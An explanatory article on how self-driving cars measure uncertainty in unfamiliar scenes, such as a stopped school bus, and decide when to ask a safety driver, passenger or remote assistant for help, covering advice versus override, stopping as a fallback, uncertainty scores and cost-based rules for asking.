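# Human correction of self-driving cars in unfamiliar situations, and how the car decides when to ask

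## People, models and unfamiliar scenes: the background

A self-driving car has hardware and software, together called the automated driving system, that can do all of the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Much of its behaviour in traffic comes from models trained on recorded or simulated driving, which are least reliable in scenes unlike those in their training data. A person can sometimes supply what a model lacks in these scenes, whether from the driver's seat, the back seat or an office many miles away. The help may be anything from a one-word answer to steering the car. Because people are slow and often busy, the car needs a way to decide which scenes justify a query, meaning a request for a person to provide information, give approval or take control.

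### A bus at the kerb

Suppose a school bus has stopped at the kerb of a city street, and cars in the next lane are passing it at ordinary speed. An automated car comes up behind the bus. Low sun washes out the bus's rear lamps, and its door is out of sight on the far side. The car should move over and pass if the bus is merely parked, but it should wait if the bus is loading children, because United States law requires it and a child may step out from in front of the bus. Federal investigators have looked into similar cases in Austin, Texas, where driverless taxis passed stopped school buses.

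A self-driving car decides what to do through a chain of software. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Perception software finds and labels the objects around the car, prediction software estimates where each will go, planning software picks the car's path, and control software turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer designs combine several steps in one network. A learned driving model is any trained part of this chain that predicts traffic or chooses the path.

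Most of the trouble at the bus comes from one part of that model, the interaction model, which infers what other road users intend, who will yield to whom, and which paths each is likely to take. It has to estimate whether the bus is about to pull out, whether a driver in the next lane will open a gap, and whether the drivers passing the bus have seen that it is empty or are breaking the law.

An early example of such learning is Hu's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2022). Hu trained a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will develop) together with a driving policy (the part that picks the car's actions) from camera images and demonstrations by expert drivers. The system predicted several possible futures for the surrounding vehicles. In one future the bus might pull away, and in another it might stand still while traffic flows round it.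 The system is unlikely to predict children crossing in front of the bus if the training footage hardly ever showed this.

An unfamiliar scene, which researchers also call out-of-distribution, is one unlike those in the training data. Buses, kerbs and passing cars may each appear thousands of times in the recordings while a particular combination of them is rare. The danger is that the interaction model will misread such a scene. For example, it may have learned from footage of delivery vans that a stationary vehicle is parked if others pass it. It would then treat every car passing a stopped bus as further evidence that the bus is parked, and the planning software would act on that mistake. The model's uncertainty may not rise when this happens, so it can be confident in a wrong conclusion.

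Acting on the mistake can make matters worse. Hu points out that computer vision developed using fixed collections of images, which researchers assumed to be independent samples from one source, and that this assumption fails for a moving machine because its actions affect what its cameras see next. Once the automated car has pulled halfway out from behind the bus, it is in a position that careful drivers seldom occupied in the recordings, so its predictions there are based on fewer examples.

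Researchers divide a model's uncertainty into two parts. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) defines it for predicting other vehicles' paths. At the bus, the model has this kind of uncertainty about what the passing traffic means, and training on a few thousand more recorded school buses might remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the scene itself. A child at the bus door may or may not drop a glove and run back for it in the next two seconds, and no amount of footage can show which will happen. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that training cannot eliminate.

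The division helps a car decide when to ask a person for help. A person can tell it that children are boarding, but nobody can tell it whether one of them will run, so the car should handle that risk by driving slowly or waiting.

In practice, the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is blurred. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found high uncertainty about the car's speed near traffic signals and unpredictable road users, but interpreted this as only partly aleatoric. It attributed some of the uncertainty about sideways movement to errors in the training labels. The hidden bus door is also hard to classify. More training data would not let a camera see through a bus, so by that test the uncertainty looks aleatoric, yet someone with a better view could remove it by telling the car what they see. For deciding whether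 to ask, it should therefore be treated as epistemic.

### Who can correct the car

The common vocabulary for people's roles comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. ISO has a technically equivalent standard with the same title and year. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 do all of the driving. A driverless taxi is a Level 4 system, which means that within limited conditions it drives and handles its own failures without relying on anyone in the car.

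A **safety driver** sits at the wheel of a test car and watches it drive. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules for test fleets from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires this person to be able to take over immediately. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists what the driver watches: events around the vehicle, the response of the steering and brakes, and how the automated driving system reacts to its surroundings. At the bus, a safety driver can lean forward, notice small feet under the bumper and brake without waiting for the car to ask. Traffic limits how much time the driver has to act. At 50 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in just over two seconds.

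Private cars with a Level 3 system demand something different of the person at the wheel, who may stop watching the road but must take over when the system asks. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person must be receptive to the request, which is less demanding than monitoring. SAE's standard compares this to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without having monitored it.

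A **passenger** is someone in the car who has no role in operating it. Passengers can see out of the windows, and one on the kerb side may have a good view of the pavement by the bus. Some designs might include an emergency stop lever. In a car with a steering wheel, a passenger may ask to drive, but a Level 4 system may delay the handover, for instance until the car is out of a tight curve. Passengers have no deadline for responding because they are not obliged to respond, and they may be asleep. A car that asks a passenger a question therefore needs a safe course of action if it gets no answer.

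A **remote assistant** sees the scene through the car's own sensors. *Fleet response*, the American driverless taxi company Waymo's account of its remote staff, lists live feeds from the exterior cameras, a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and a rewind function. Rewinding could help at the bus, where footage from ten seconds earlier may show children walking towards the door. The assistant has only as long as the car can safely wait, which may be half a minute behind a stationary bus and no time at all if the car is already alongside it. The scene can also change before the answer arrives, and Waymo gives this as the reason its system keeps using its own information during the wait and afterwards.

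### Four kinds of input, and who has the last word

These people can give the car four kinds of input. An input can be an override, which replaces the car's own conclusion or action, or advice, which the car may reject. For three of the four kinds, which one it is depends on how the engineers wrote the software.

| Input | At the bus | Advice or override |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a factual question | The person reports that children are boarding | Advice if the software weighs the report against its sensors; an override if it treats the report as settled |
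| Approving a proposed plan | The car offers to pass at walking pace and the person agrees | Advice if the car may still hold back; a refusal that the car must obey is an override |
| Drawing a path | The person marks a line round the bus | Advice if the software checks the line and may reject it; an override if it follows the line regardless |
| Taking control | The person brakes or steers | Always an override |

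Waymo describes a system in which staff advise the car. When cones stand in an unusual pattern, the car may ask which lane they close. Staff can also ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for it to consider. The automated driving system evaluates each input and stays in control, and it may stop despite the input if it calculates that stopping is safest.

A single message can carry two kinds of input, an answer to a factual question and approval of a plan. In an example from J3016, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, identifies it as an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. If the assistant has misidentified the object, a car that treats the message as advice may still catch the error with its own sensors.

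Letting a human report override the interaction model works better when the model is wrong. Suppose the model assigns a high probability to the bus being parked when it isn't. If the software weighs the report against that estimate, the report may not change the car's decision, whereas an override would keep the car behind the bus. Designers have to decide whether it is worse to follow a mistaken person or to disregard a correct one, and the right choice depends on how often people and models are wrong in the scenes that trigger queries.

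### Assistance and driving from a distance

People outside the car can help it in two ways, which news reports often confuse. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice, given in response to an event, that lets a driverless car continue its trip when its system "encounters a situation it cannot manage". The system still does all the driving. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and has the authority to overrule the system. SAE's J3016 avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because writers use it for both.

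Under J3016, whether someone is a remote driver depends on whether they perform the driving and has little to do with their distance from the car. Someone who parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob is a remote driver, even when sitting in the back seat. An assistant a thousand miles away who draws a path round a construction site is not a remote driver, as long as the car does its own steering and braking along the path. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver either, because the officer only changes the conditions to which the car responds.

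Regulators have largely adopted the distinction. The California DMV rewrote its definitions of both roles to match J3016 after companies objected to an earlier draft. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on the approval of automated driving systems, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. The drafters had used the terms "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" without agreeing on definitions. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would clarify that both terms mean support for a system that is still performing the entire driving task.

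### Why stopping is not always safe

When help does not come, or would not come in time, the car's usual fallback is to stop. J3016 calls this a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 4 the system must be able to reach this condition without human help. It may stop the car in its current path or use a longer manoeuvre to take it out of moving traffic. The guidance for the draft UN rules, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, also allows the car to stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

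J3016 gives two triggers for this fallback, a system failure and an exit from the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system was designed for. The bus scene involves neither, because the hardware works and the street, weather and speed are all within the design. Tandon and colleagues describe a wider use in practice, with cars slowing, pulling over or stopping whenever uncertainty arises. The logic is that a car that moves less has fewer ways to hit something.

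Other people still have to deal with the stationary car. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) separates the minimal risk condition from the manoeuvre that leads to it, since a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings may end in a stable stop and still cause a crash on the way. The distinction draws on an earlier study in which some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that, on their assumptions, the strategy could count as unsafe.

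Obstruction is the better documented hazard. Tandon and colleagues collected public accounts of it from news reports, hearings and court papers. In 2023, about ten driverless taxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over, as their safety response required, but still partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a car reportedly stopped in the roadway near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it away. Tandon and colleagues chose these cases because stopping had gone badly, so they show that this harm occurs, but not how often, and they leave out the stops that prevented a collision.

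Whether the car can safely stop behind the bus depends on whether the bus is loading children or parked, which the car does not know. Waiting is correct if children are boarding, but behind a parked bus it blocks a lane for as long as the bus stays there. Stopping halfway through overtaking is the worst choice, since the car then blocks the next lane as well and may hide a crossing child from other drivers. A query sent before the car pulls out causes some delay, but one sent from alongside the bus may come too late to help.

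A car that can call a remote operator still needs a safe way to stop without one. Brettin and colleagues consider a car that calls an operator at a construction site because the site lies outside its operational design domain. If the connection fails partway through, the car has only its own system, which was not designed for those conditions. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it. They propose permitting remote operation only where a separate system, built solely for this purpose, can bring the car to a minimal risk condition without the link.

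## How a car measures what its model does not know, and when asking pays

As the car comes up behind the stopped bus, it has a second or two to decide whether to send a query. Its software computes an uncertainty score from the learned driving model and compares it with a threshold. Engineers can build the score in several ways, each based on an assumption about how unfamiliar scenes show up inside a neural network. The decision to ask also depends on how good the answer is likely to be and how much time is left to use it.

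### Scores from a single prediction

The cheapest scores come from the prediction itself. Suppose the interaction model gives a probability of 0.9 that a car in the next lane will yield. The software can use the probability of the likeliest outcome as a measure of confidence, or it can compute the prediction's entropy, which expresses in bits how far the prediction is from certainty. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy is

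H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 1 when p is 0.5. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists both scores and, for models that predict a quantity such as speed, the standard deviation of the output.

Neither score shows where the doubt comes from. A model may output 0.5 because drivers in that position yield half the time, or because it has had almost no examples to learn from. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) demonstrated this in a simulated classification task, where entropy reached its maximum at two points, although nearly all the uncertainty was aleatoric at one and all of it was epistemic at the other.

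A network's output may also show no uncertainty. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) starts from the finding that modern networks tend to make overconfident predictions in unfamiliar situations, when they should abstain.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The models learn much the same thing where training data are plentiful, but they tend to differ where data are sparse, because several answers fit the data equally well. Their disagreement therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

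The usual measure of disagreement is mutual information. Let M members give the predictions p₁ to p_M, and let p̄ be their plain average. Now imagine drawing one member at random to make the prediction. As long as nobody knows which member was drawn, the uncertainty about the outcome is H(p̄), the entropy of the average. Once the member is known, what remains is that member's own entropy, which on average is (1/M) Σ H(p_m). The difference is the information that the identity of the member carries about the outcome:

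I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

The formula also follows from the definition of mutual information, which here is the average over members of Σ p_m(y) log₂[p_m(y)/p̄(y)], summed over the outcomes y. Splitting the logarithm gives H(p̄) minus the members' mean entropy. This difference is never negative, and it is zero only when all members agree. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) describes the standard reading, in which H(p̄) is the total uncertainty, the members' mean entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) also uses plain averages for a finite set of models.

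Suppose three models each estimate the probability that the other car will yield:

| Three estimates | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

A car that used only the average would treat these cases alike. Disagreement between models trained on the same recordings suggests that the recordings are not enough to determine the right prediction. Models that all predict 0.5 may have learned from ample data that drivers here yield half the time.

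A five-member ensemble needs five training runs and roughly five times the computing in the car. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on planning a car's path, says that this significantly raises the cost of deployment. Some designs save computing by giving one network several output heads on a shared encoder, the part that turns sensor data into features. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* uses this design and measures how much the heads differ in the rewards they predict for each action. However, the heads are less independent than separate networks. If the shared encoder discards a detail such as a faint flashing lamp, no head can recover it.

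The main assumption is that missing knowledge makes the ensemble's members disagree. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), which uses an ensemble to train a driving system, calls disagreement a heuristic proxy. Its ensemble predicts only what the car will observe next, so a hidden vehicle may cause no disagreement if the visible traffic is easy to predict. The same could happen with children hidden by the bus.

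**Monte Carlo dropout** gets a similar effect from one trained network. The software runs the network many times on the same scene, randomly switching off some of its internal units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Engineers train the network only once, but the car must run it twenty times to get twenty outputs. The method assumes that these altered versions of the network differ in the way that plausible alternative models would. But they all come from a single training run, and the amount of variation depends partly on how many units engineers choose to switch off.

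**Evidential networks** need only one run. For each outcome, the network outputs a positive number that works like a count of the evidence for it. Counts of 50 for "will yield" and 50 for "won't yield" give a probability of 0.5 with a lot of evidence behind it, whereas counts of 1 and 1 give the same probability with almost none. The counts define a spread of possible probabilities (a Dirichlet distribution), and the mutual-information formula applies to this too. It gives less than 0.01 bits of epistemic uncertainty for 50 and 50, and about 0.28 bits for 1 and 1. Corbière built a measure on such networks to detect ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs.

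The evidential approach assumes that the counts will fall in unfamiliar scenes, but ordinary training contains no such scenes from which the network could learn this. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, cites a 2022 proof by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman that minimising a loss does not push a network to represent this second layer of uncertainty faithfully.

### Distance, reconstruction and prediction sets

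Other detectors measure how much the scene resembles the training data, without using the network's prediction. A distance detector measures how far the features the network computes for the scene are from those of the training scenes. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, measures the distance from the average of the training features and scales it by how much those features vary in each direction. A density detector fits a probability distribution to the training features and flags scenes whose features fall where the density is low. Both methods need only one run of the network and some stored statistics.

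Distance methods assume that unfamiliar inputs lie relatively far from the centres of the training classes (*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, 2024). This fails if the network has learned to discard the features that make a scene unusual. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) describe networks that map unrelated inputs onto the features of training examples, so no later layer can distinguish them from familiar ones. Spectral normalisation, a constraint on the network's weights, helps to preserve distances. It improved the epistemic estimates of the four methods they tested that use a single network's features, but not those of ensembles or dropout.

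Wizgall and colleagues also showed that distance and disagreement catch different kinds of novelty. They trained models on chemical measurements of white wine and tested whether the models' uncertainty would pick out red wine. They scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen red wine gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen white one, where 0.5 is guessing. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.98 and an ensemble of networks 0.97. They then compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, so the reds differed mainly in how their features combined. Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.54 and the ensemble to 0.67, which was the best of the 17 methods on this test. The bus scene is closer to this harder test, because each object in it is ordinary and only the combination is rare.

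A reconstruction detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it on ordinary driving scenes, and the detector scores each new image by how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. This adds another network to train and run. The method also relies on the autoencoder rebuilding unfamiliar scenes badly. But it may rebuild a bus, a kerb and a passing car well even if that combination never appeared in training, and it may do badly on a familiar street full of leaves and shadows. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* adds that none of these detectors clearly explains why it flagged an input. A car that can't tell which part of the scene is unfamiliar will struggle to ask a person a useful question.

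Engineers can also train a detector directly on both ordinary and unfamiliar scenes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* warns that such a detector will probably do well on the kinds of unfamiliar scenes it was trained on and fail on others.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes with a statistical guarantee that it includes the true one. Engineers might take 99 recorded scenes that were not used in training and score each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. They use the 90th-lowest score as the cut-off. In a new scene, the car keeps every outcome that scores at or below the cut-off. If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, the true outcome's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. The car can ask a human whenever the set contains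 outcomes that call for different actions, such as "boarding" and "parked".

The extra computing is trivial, and the guarantee holds however poor the model is, since a poor model just produces larger sets. But the guarantee requires the new scene to be exchangeable with the calibration scenes, meaning that any order of the 100 scenes is equally likely. This fails when the distribution of scenes shifts. If the model does worse on stopped school buses than on the calibration scenes, the scores for buses will tend to rank near the top, and the set will omit the correct answer more than 10% of the time. A model that gives "parked" a probability of 0.97 may produce a set containing only "parked", with no sign that the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can give more weight to calibration scenes that resemble the new conditions, but only if they know how conditions have changed.

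Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all scenes. If stopped school buses appear in 1% of scenes, the sets could leave out the correct answer in every one of those scenes and still meet the guarantee.

### Whether the scores separate the two kinds of uncertainty

A car that asks for help when its epistemic uncertainty is high needs a score that increases with what its model doesn't know and is unaffected by randomness. Researchers disagree about whether the standard measures do this.

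Mucsányi and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the methods whose output the entropy formula can split, the aleatoric and epistemic scores rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in that collection, but they estimated this correlation at no more than 0.45. These scores would therefore give a car little basis for deciding when to ask and when to slow down instead.

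Later work has partly revised this picture. Wizgall and colleagues took real inputs from 13 datasets and generated the outcomes from known random processes, so they could calculate the true uncertainty of each kind. The two true uncertainties were correlated in their data, at 0.42 when they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread among the functions that could have produced the data. Compared with that true correlation, the scores of most methods were only slightly too correlated, and those of the ordinary ensemble were slightly less correlated than they should have been.

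But well-separated scores can still be inaccurate. The methods' epistemic scores had rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.69 with a broader measure of the truth that also counts the model's own errors, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric scores. These results all came from tables of numbers with a single quantity to predict, which is much simpler than traffic. The problem may be worse in larger networks, since *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the epistemic score can vanish as a network grows.

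Other critics object to the split itself. *probly* (2026), which presents software for measuring uncertainty, calls the entropy formula standard practice but cites work showing that it lacks several properties expected of a principled split. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the type of model and its inputs.

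Young proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more training data would remove, contradicts its usual measure, mutual information. In Young's construction, a hidden fact determines the outcome in one region, but all the training data come from another region, where that fact has no effect. Measured by the mutual information between the hidden fact and the outcome, all the uncertainty is epistemic, yet no amount of further data from the same source reduces it. One observation from the region where the fact matters removes it completely. Similarly, if a fleet recorded only in towns without school buses, a million more hours there would not teach the model whether traffic may pass a bus with flashing lamps, but a person who knows the rule could settle it in one answer.

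A fleet that meets such buses very rarely has nearly the same problem. If one recording in 100,000 is informative, Young's bounds imply that the fleet needs on the order of 100,000 recordings before the uncertainty falls much.

Young also found that ensembles can miss this kind of ignorance. In a noisy version of the construction, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits. Disagreement within ensembles of eight small networks fell from about 0.33 bits to 0.0005 bits during training, because every member converged on the same hedged prediction of 0.5. Three models that all give 0.5 may therefore reflect either well-documented chance or ignorance that all three share. Young's proof of this collapse covers ensembles whose training pushes every member towards one best prediction. For ensembles whose members fit a single fixed dataset exactly, as ordinary deep ensembles nearly do, Young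 shows in a simplified linear case that disagreement depends on the spread of the starting weights.

The size of an epistemic score is little help to a car deciding whether to ask until engineers have checked such scores against errors on the road. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for everything researchers want to express, and proposes starting from the decision and the loss attached to it. Engineers can build a rule for asking in the same way.

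### A rule for asking

Let q be the chance that the car makes an error if it acts alone, and h the chance that an error still occurs after it asks. Let L be the cost of an error and c the cost of the delay that asking causes, both in the same units. Acting alone has an expected cost of qL. Asking has an expected cost of hL + c. The car should ask when

qL > hL + c

or, put another way, when q − h > c/L. The person has to reduce the chance of error by more than the ratio of the delay's cost to the error's cost.

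If q = 0.05, L = 1000 and c = 10, acting alone has an expected loss of 50. When h is 0.02, asking has an expected loss of 20 + 10 = 30, so the car should ask. When h is 0.045, perhaps because the remote assistant has the same blocked view of the bus door as the car, the expected loss from asking is 45 + 10 = 55, so the car should not ask. The car is equally uncertain in both cases, but the help is less reliable in the second. The break-even point is h = 0.04.

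The severity of a possible error matters as much. If the penalty for an error is 10,000, the expected penalty is 500 when the car acts alone and 450 + 10 = 460 when it asks, so even the poor answer is worth having. The penalty for delay should include the passenger's time, the obstruction to traffic behind, and the attention of a remote assistant whom another car may need.

Some recent systems decide whether to ask by estimating how useful an answer would be, rather than by the size of the uncertainty. *When to Ask for Help* (Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes one for an off-road vehicle that can call on a drone to look at the ground ahead. The vehicle constantly generates 128 candidate paths and scores them by how likely they are to be clear. If the score stays low for two seconds, the software rescores the same paths as though the uncertain patches of ground were clear, and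 again as though they were blocked. It sends for the drone only if one of these assumptions would improve the score enough. Even large uncertainty about ground that no path crosses doesn't affect the score, so it doesn't trigger a request.

In 180 simulated trials, the vehicle reached its goal 98.9% of the time, and the drone flew 87.7% less than one that mapped continuously. Samineni and colleagues acknowledge that the test is optimistic, because it considers the best possible answer and ignores how likely that answer is.

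In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead average over the possible answers. Their simulated car can consult a large vision-language model on a remote computer. Before asking, it samples plausible versions of the scene, plans a path for each, and calculates how much better those paths score on average than the path it would choose under cautious assumptions. It subtracts penalties for the request and the expected delay, and asks only if the remainder exceeds a threshold. On a 110-metre route with seven vehicles and four objects that the car's detector had never been trained on, this car asked twice and finished in 22.4 seconds. A car that asked every five seconds made four requests and took 24.1 seconds, and one that never asked took 25.9 seconds.

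Chen and colleagues assume that the remote model gives reliable guidance whenever it answers in time, which means assuming a low h. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, dropped that assumption for a robot that explores unknown terrain under human supervision. They trained the robot on records of past missions to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much a person's intervention would help. In simulation with expert-like helpers, a robot that asked whenever it had been stuck for a fixed time explored 199 square metres. A crude version of their system, which asked when predicted progress was low but the predicted benefit of help was not, explored 219. The full system, which also learned the longer-term consequences of asking, explored 232.

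Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot while also checking images. With the learned system, the robot made 10.7 requests per session, compared with 17.0 with fixed thresholds, and explored more ground. The share of requests that led to a useful intervention rose from 47% to 63%. However, a car in traffic cannot always wait safely for help the way a robot in an empty tunnel usually can.

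### Asking, slowing or stopping before a deadline

A correct answer is useless if it arrives after the car has passed the bus. Chen and colleagues' rule therefore also requires that the reply be likely to arrive before the car reaches the first obstacle that forces a decision. When a reply arrives, the software checks that it still fits the car's position and the drivable road. If it doesn't, the software uses its own plan.

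The car also has choices besides carrying on and asking. Extending the example above with invented but plausible numbers, and assuming for now that any reply comes in time:

| Action at the bus | Chance of error | Expected cost of error | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at normal speed | 0.05 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ask, then act on the reply | 0.02 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Pass at walking pace | 0.03 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
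| Stop until the bus moves | 0.005 | 5 | 40 | 45 |

Asking is best if the reply is sure to arrive in time. Let r be the chance that it does, and suppose that without a reply the car passes at walking pace, after a penalty of 10 for waiting. The expected penalty for asking is then 30r + 45(1 − r), which is below the 35 for slowing down without asking only if r is greater than two-thirds. If a slow connection or a busy assistant makes r lower than that, the car does better to slow down without asking.

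If the car detects movement near the bus's front bumper, the chance of error at walking pace might double to 0.06, raising the total for that option to 65. Stopping, at 45, becomes the best fallback. Asking while moving is now worthwhile only if r is above 0.4, since a failed request adds 10 to the 45.

Slowing and asking can also work together. Over the last 30 metres to the bus, driving at 15 km/h instead of 50 gives a person seven seconds to look at a screen instead of two. A car that brakes gently as it sends the query is therefore more likely to get a reply in time. One that has stopped safely behind the bus can ask without a deadline, though blocking the lane causes more trouble the longer it waits. Slowing also adds risk if the traffic behind is fast or close.

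### Setting the threshold

The rule requires a probability of error, but most detectors produce something else, such as 0.35 bits of disagreement or a distance with no natural unit. Engineers have to convert these scores to error rates using validation data, which are recorded or simulated scenes not used to train the model. They can group the scenes by score and count how often the model was wrong in each group. Suppose the model errs in 0.5% of scenes with less than 0.1 bits of disagreement, 2% of those between 0.1 and 0.3, and 6% of those above 0.3. With h = 0.02 and c/L = 0.01, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 3%, so the car should ask when disagreement exceeds about 0.3 bits. A better-informed or quicker helper would justify a lower threshold.

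Chen and colleagues set one of their thresholds more simply. Their car treats an object as possibly unknown when the detector's confidence falls below a cut-off. They chose the cut-off that maximized the share of unknown objects below it plus the share of known objects above it in the validation scenes. This method doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is, or for how rare unknown objects are on real roads, which strongly affects the number of false alarms. These omissions are tolerable in their system because the cut-off only selects candidates, and the car then uses the estimated planning benefit to decide whether to ask.

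They then tested the cut-off on scenes containing six types of unknown object absent from the training and validation scenes. The share of unknown objects it caught dropped from 71% to 61%. The best cut-off for the new scenes would have been 0.75, only slightly below the 0.8 they used, but they could have known that only after the test. A cut-off tuned on one set of unknown objects may work less well on others, a weakness shared by conformal guarantees.

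A threshold can also apply over time, because a car may replan ten times a second and a single high score may be noise that the next plan corrects. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studied a monitor for driving models that write out their reasoning. The monitor raises a warning when the planned path doesn't match the written reasons, but its alarm sounds only when enough of the last five checks, covering 0.4 seconds, have produced warnings. No one has tested whether acting on such alarms would make driving safer. Waiting for a persistent signal also leaves less time before the deadline. At 50 km/h, a car travels between five and six metres in 0.4 seconds and nearly 28 metres in two seconds, which is how long Samineni and colleagues' off-road vehicle waits.

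### Is high epistemic uncertainty a good reason to ask?

Epistemic uncertainty can help a car decide when to ask a person, because it marks scenes where the model lacks knowledge that the person may have. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) reports a favourable example, although the helper was a second layer of software. The baseline driving model had never seen animals in training and failed to recognise any that stood in the road. Its epistemic uncertainty was high in those frames, and when the score passed a threshold, the software applied a set of common-sense rules. A person could have filled the same role, since almost anyone can recognise an animal such as a cow.

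A high uncertainty score is evidence about q but not about h, and a scene that is strange to the model may be strange to the person too. A remote assistant who looks through the car's cameras at the wrong side of the bus can't see the door any better than the car can. The assistant may know that buses often stop at this corner when school ends, which would help, or may guess, which would not. Until someone measures how often people answer correctly in that kind of scene, a threshold on the model's uncertainty relies on an untested assumption about the person.

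A high uncertainty score may also concern something that doesn't affect what the car should do. The model may be unable to tell whether a shape on the far pavement is a statue or a street performer, but the car will drive past at the same speed either way. Samineni, Chen and their colleagues built tests to screen out such questions.

A model that is confident and wrong is more dangerous, because the car then doesn't ask for help. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs. It may label an airplane as one of the two with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate them. They argue that uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different, so that no simple fix will make uncertainty scores reliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Larger models, more data and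 better estimates of epistemic uncertainty did not remove the problem in their tests.

An interaction model would behave like this classifier if it had learned from delivery vans that a vehicle is parked when others pass it. Three such models, trained on the same footage, might give probabilities of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.97 that the bus is parked. Their disagreement is close to zero and each has low entropy, so the car passes the bus without asking. Estimating the value of an answer doesn't help either, because the software samples plausible scenes from the model's own predictions, and hardly any of them contain children. Protection has to come from something that doesn't share the mistake, such as a fixed rule about school buses, a detector that uses different information, or a safety driver who takes over without being asked.

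Asking can also help when epistemic uncertainty is low. If the model has learned from thousands of examples that drivers in this position yield half the time, its members will all give a probability of 0.5, and a car that asks only when they disagree will not ask. As with the hidden bus door, more recordings would not help, but a person with a better view could, such as a passenger who sees the other driver wave the car through. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the general point that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty classed as irreducible.

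## What a person's answer changes in the car's model of other road users

After the car behind the bus sends its query, a person has to work out what the interaction model got wrong, and the software has to determine how much to change in response to the answer. The answer can correct a fact about the current scene, change the car's estimate of what another road user intends, or, through retraining, change the model in every car in the fleet. A correction that affects more scenes increases both the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one.

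### What a reviewer needs to see

Remote staff usually connect to a car without knowing what led up to its query. Experts consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that the operator first checks and confirms the notification, then connects to the car and assesses the situation. These steps delay any answer.

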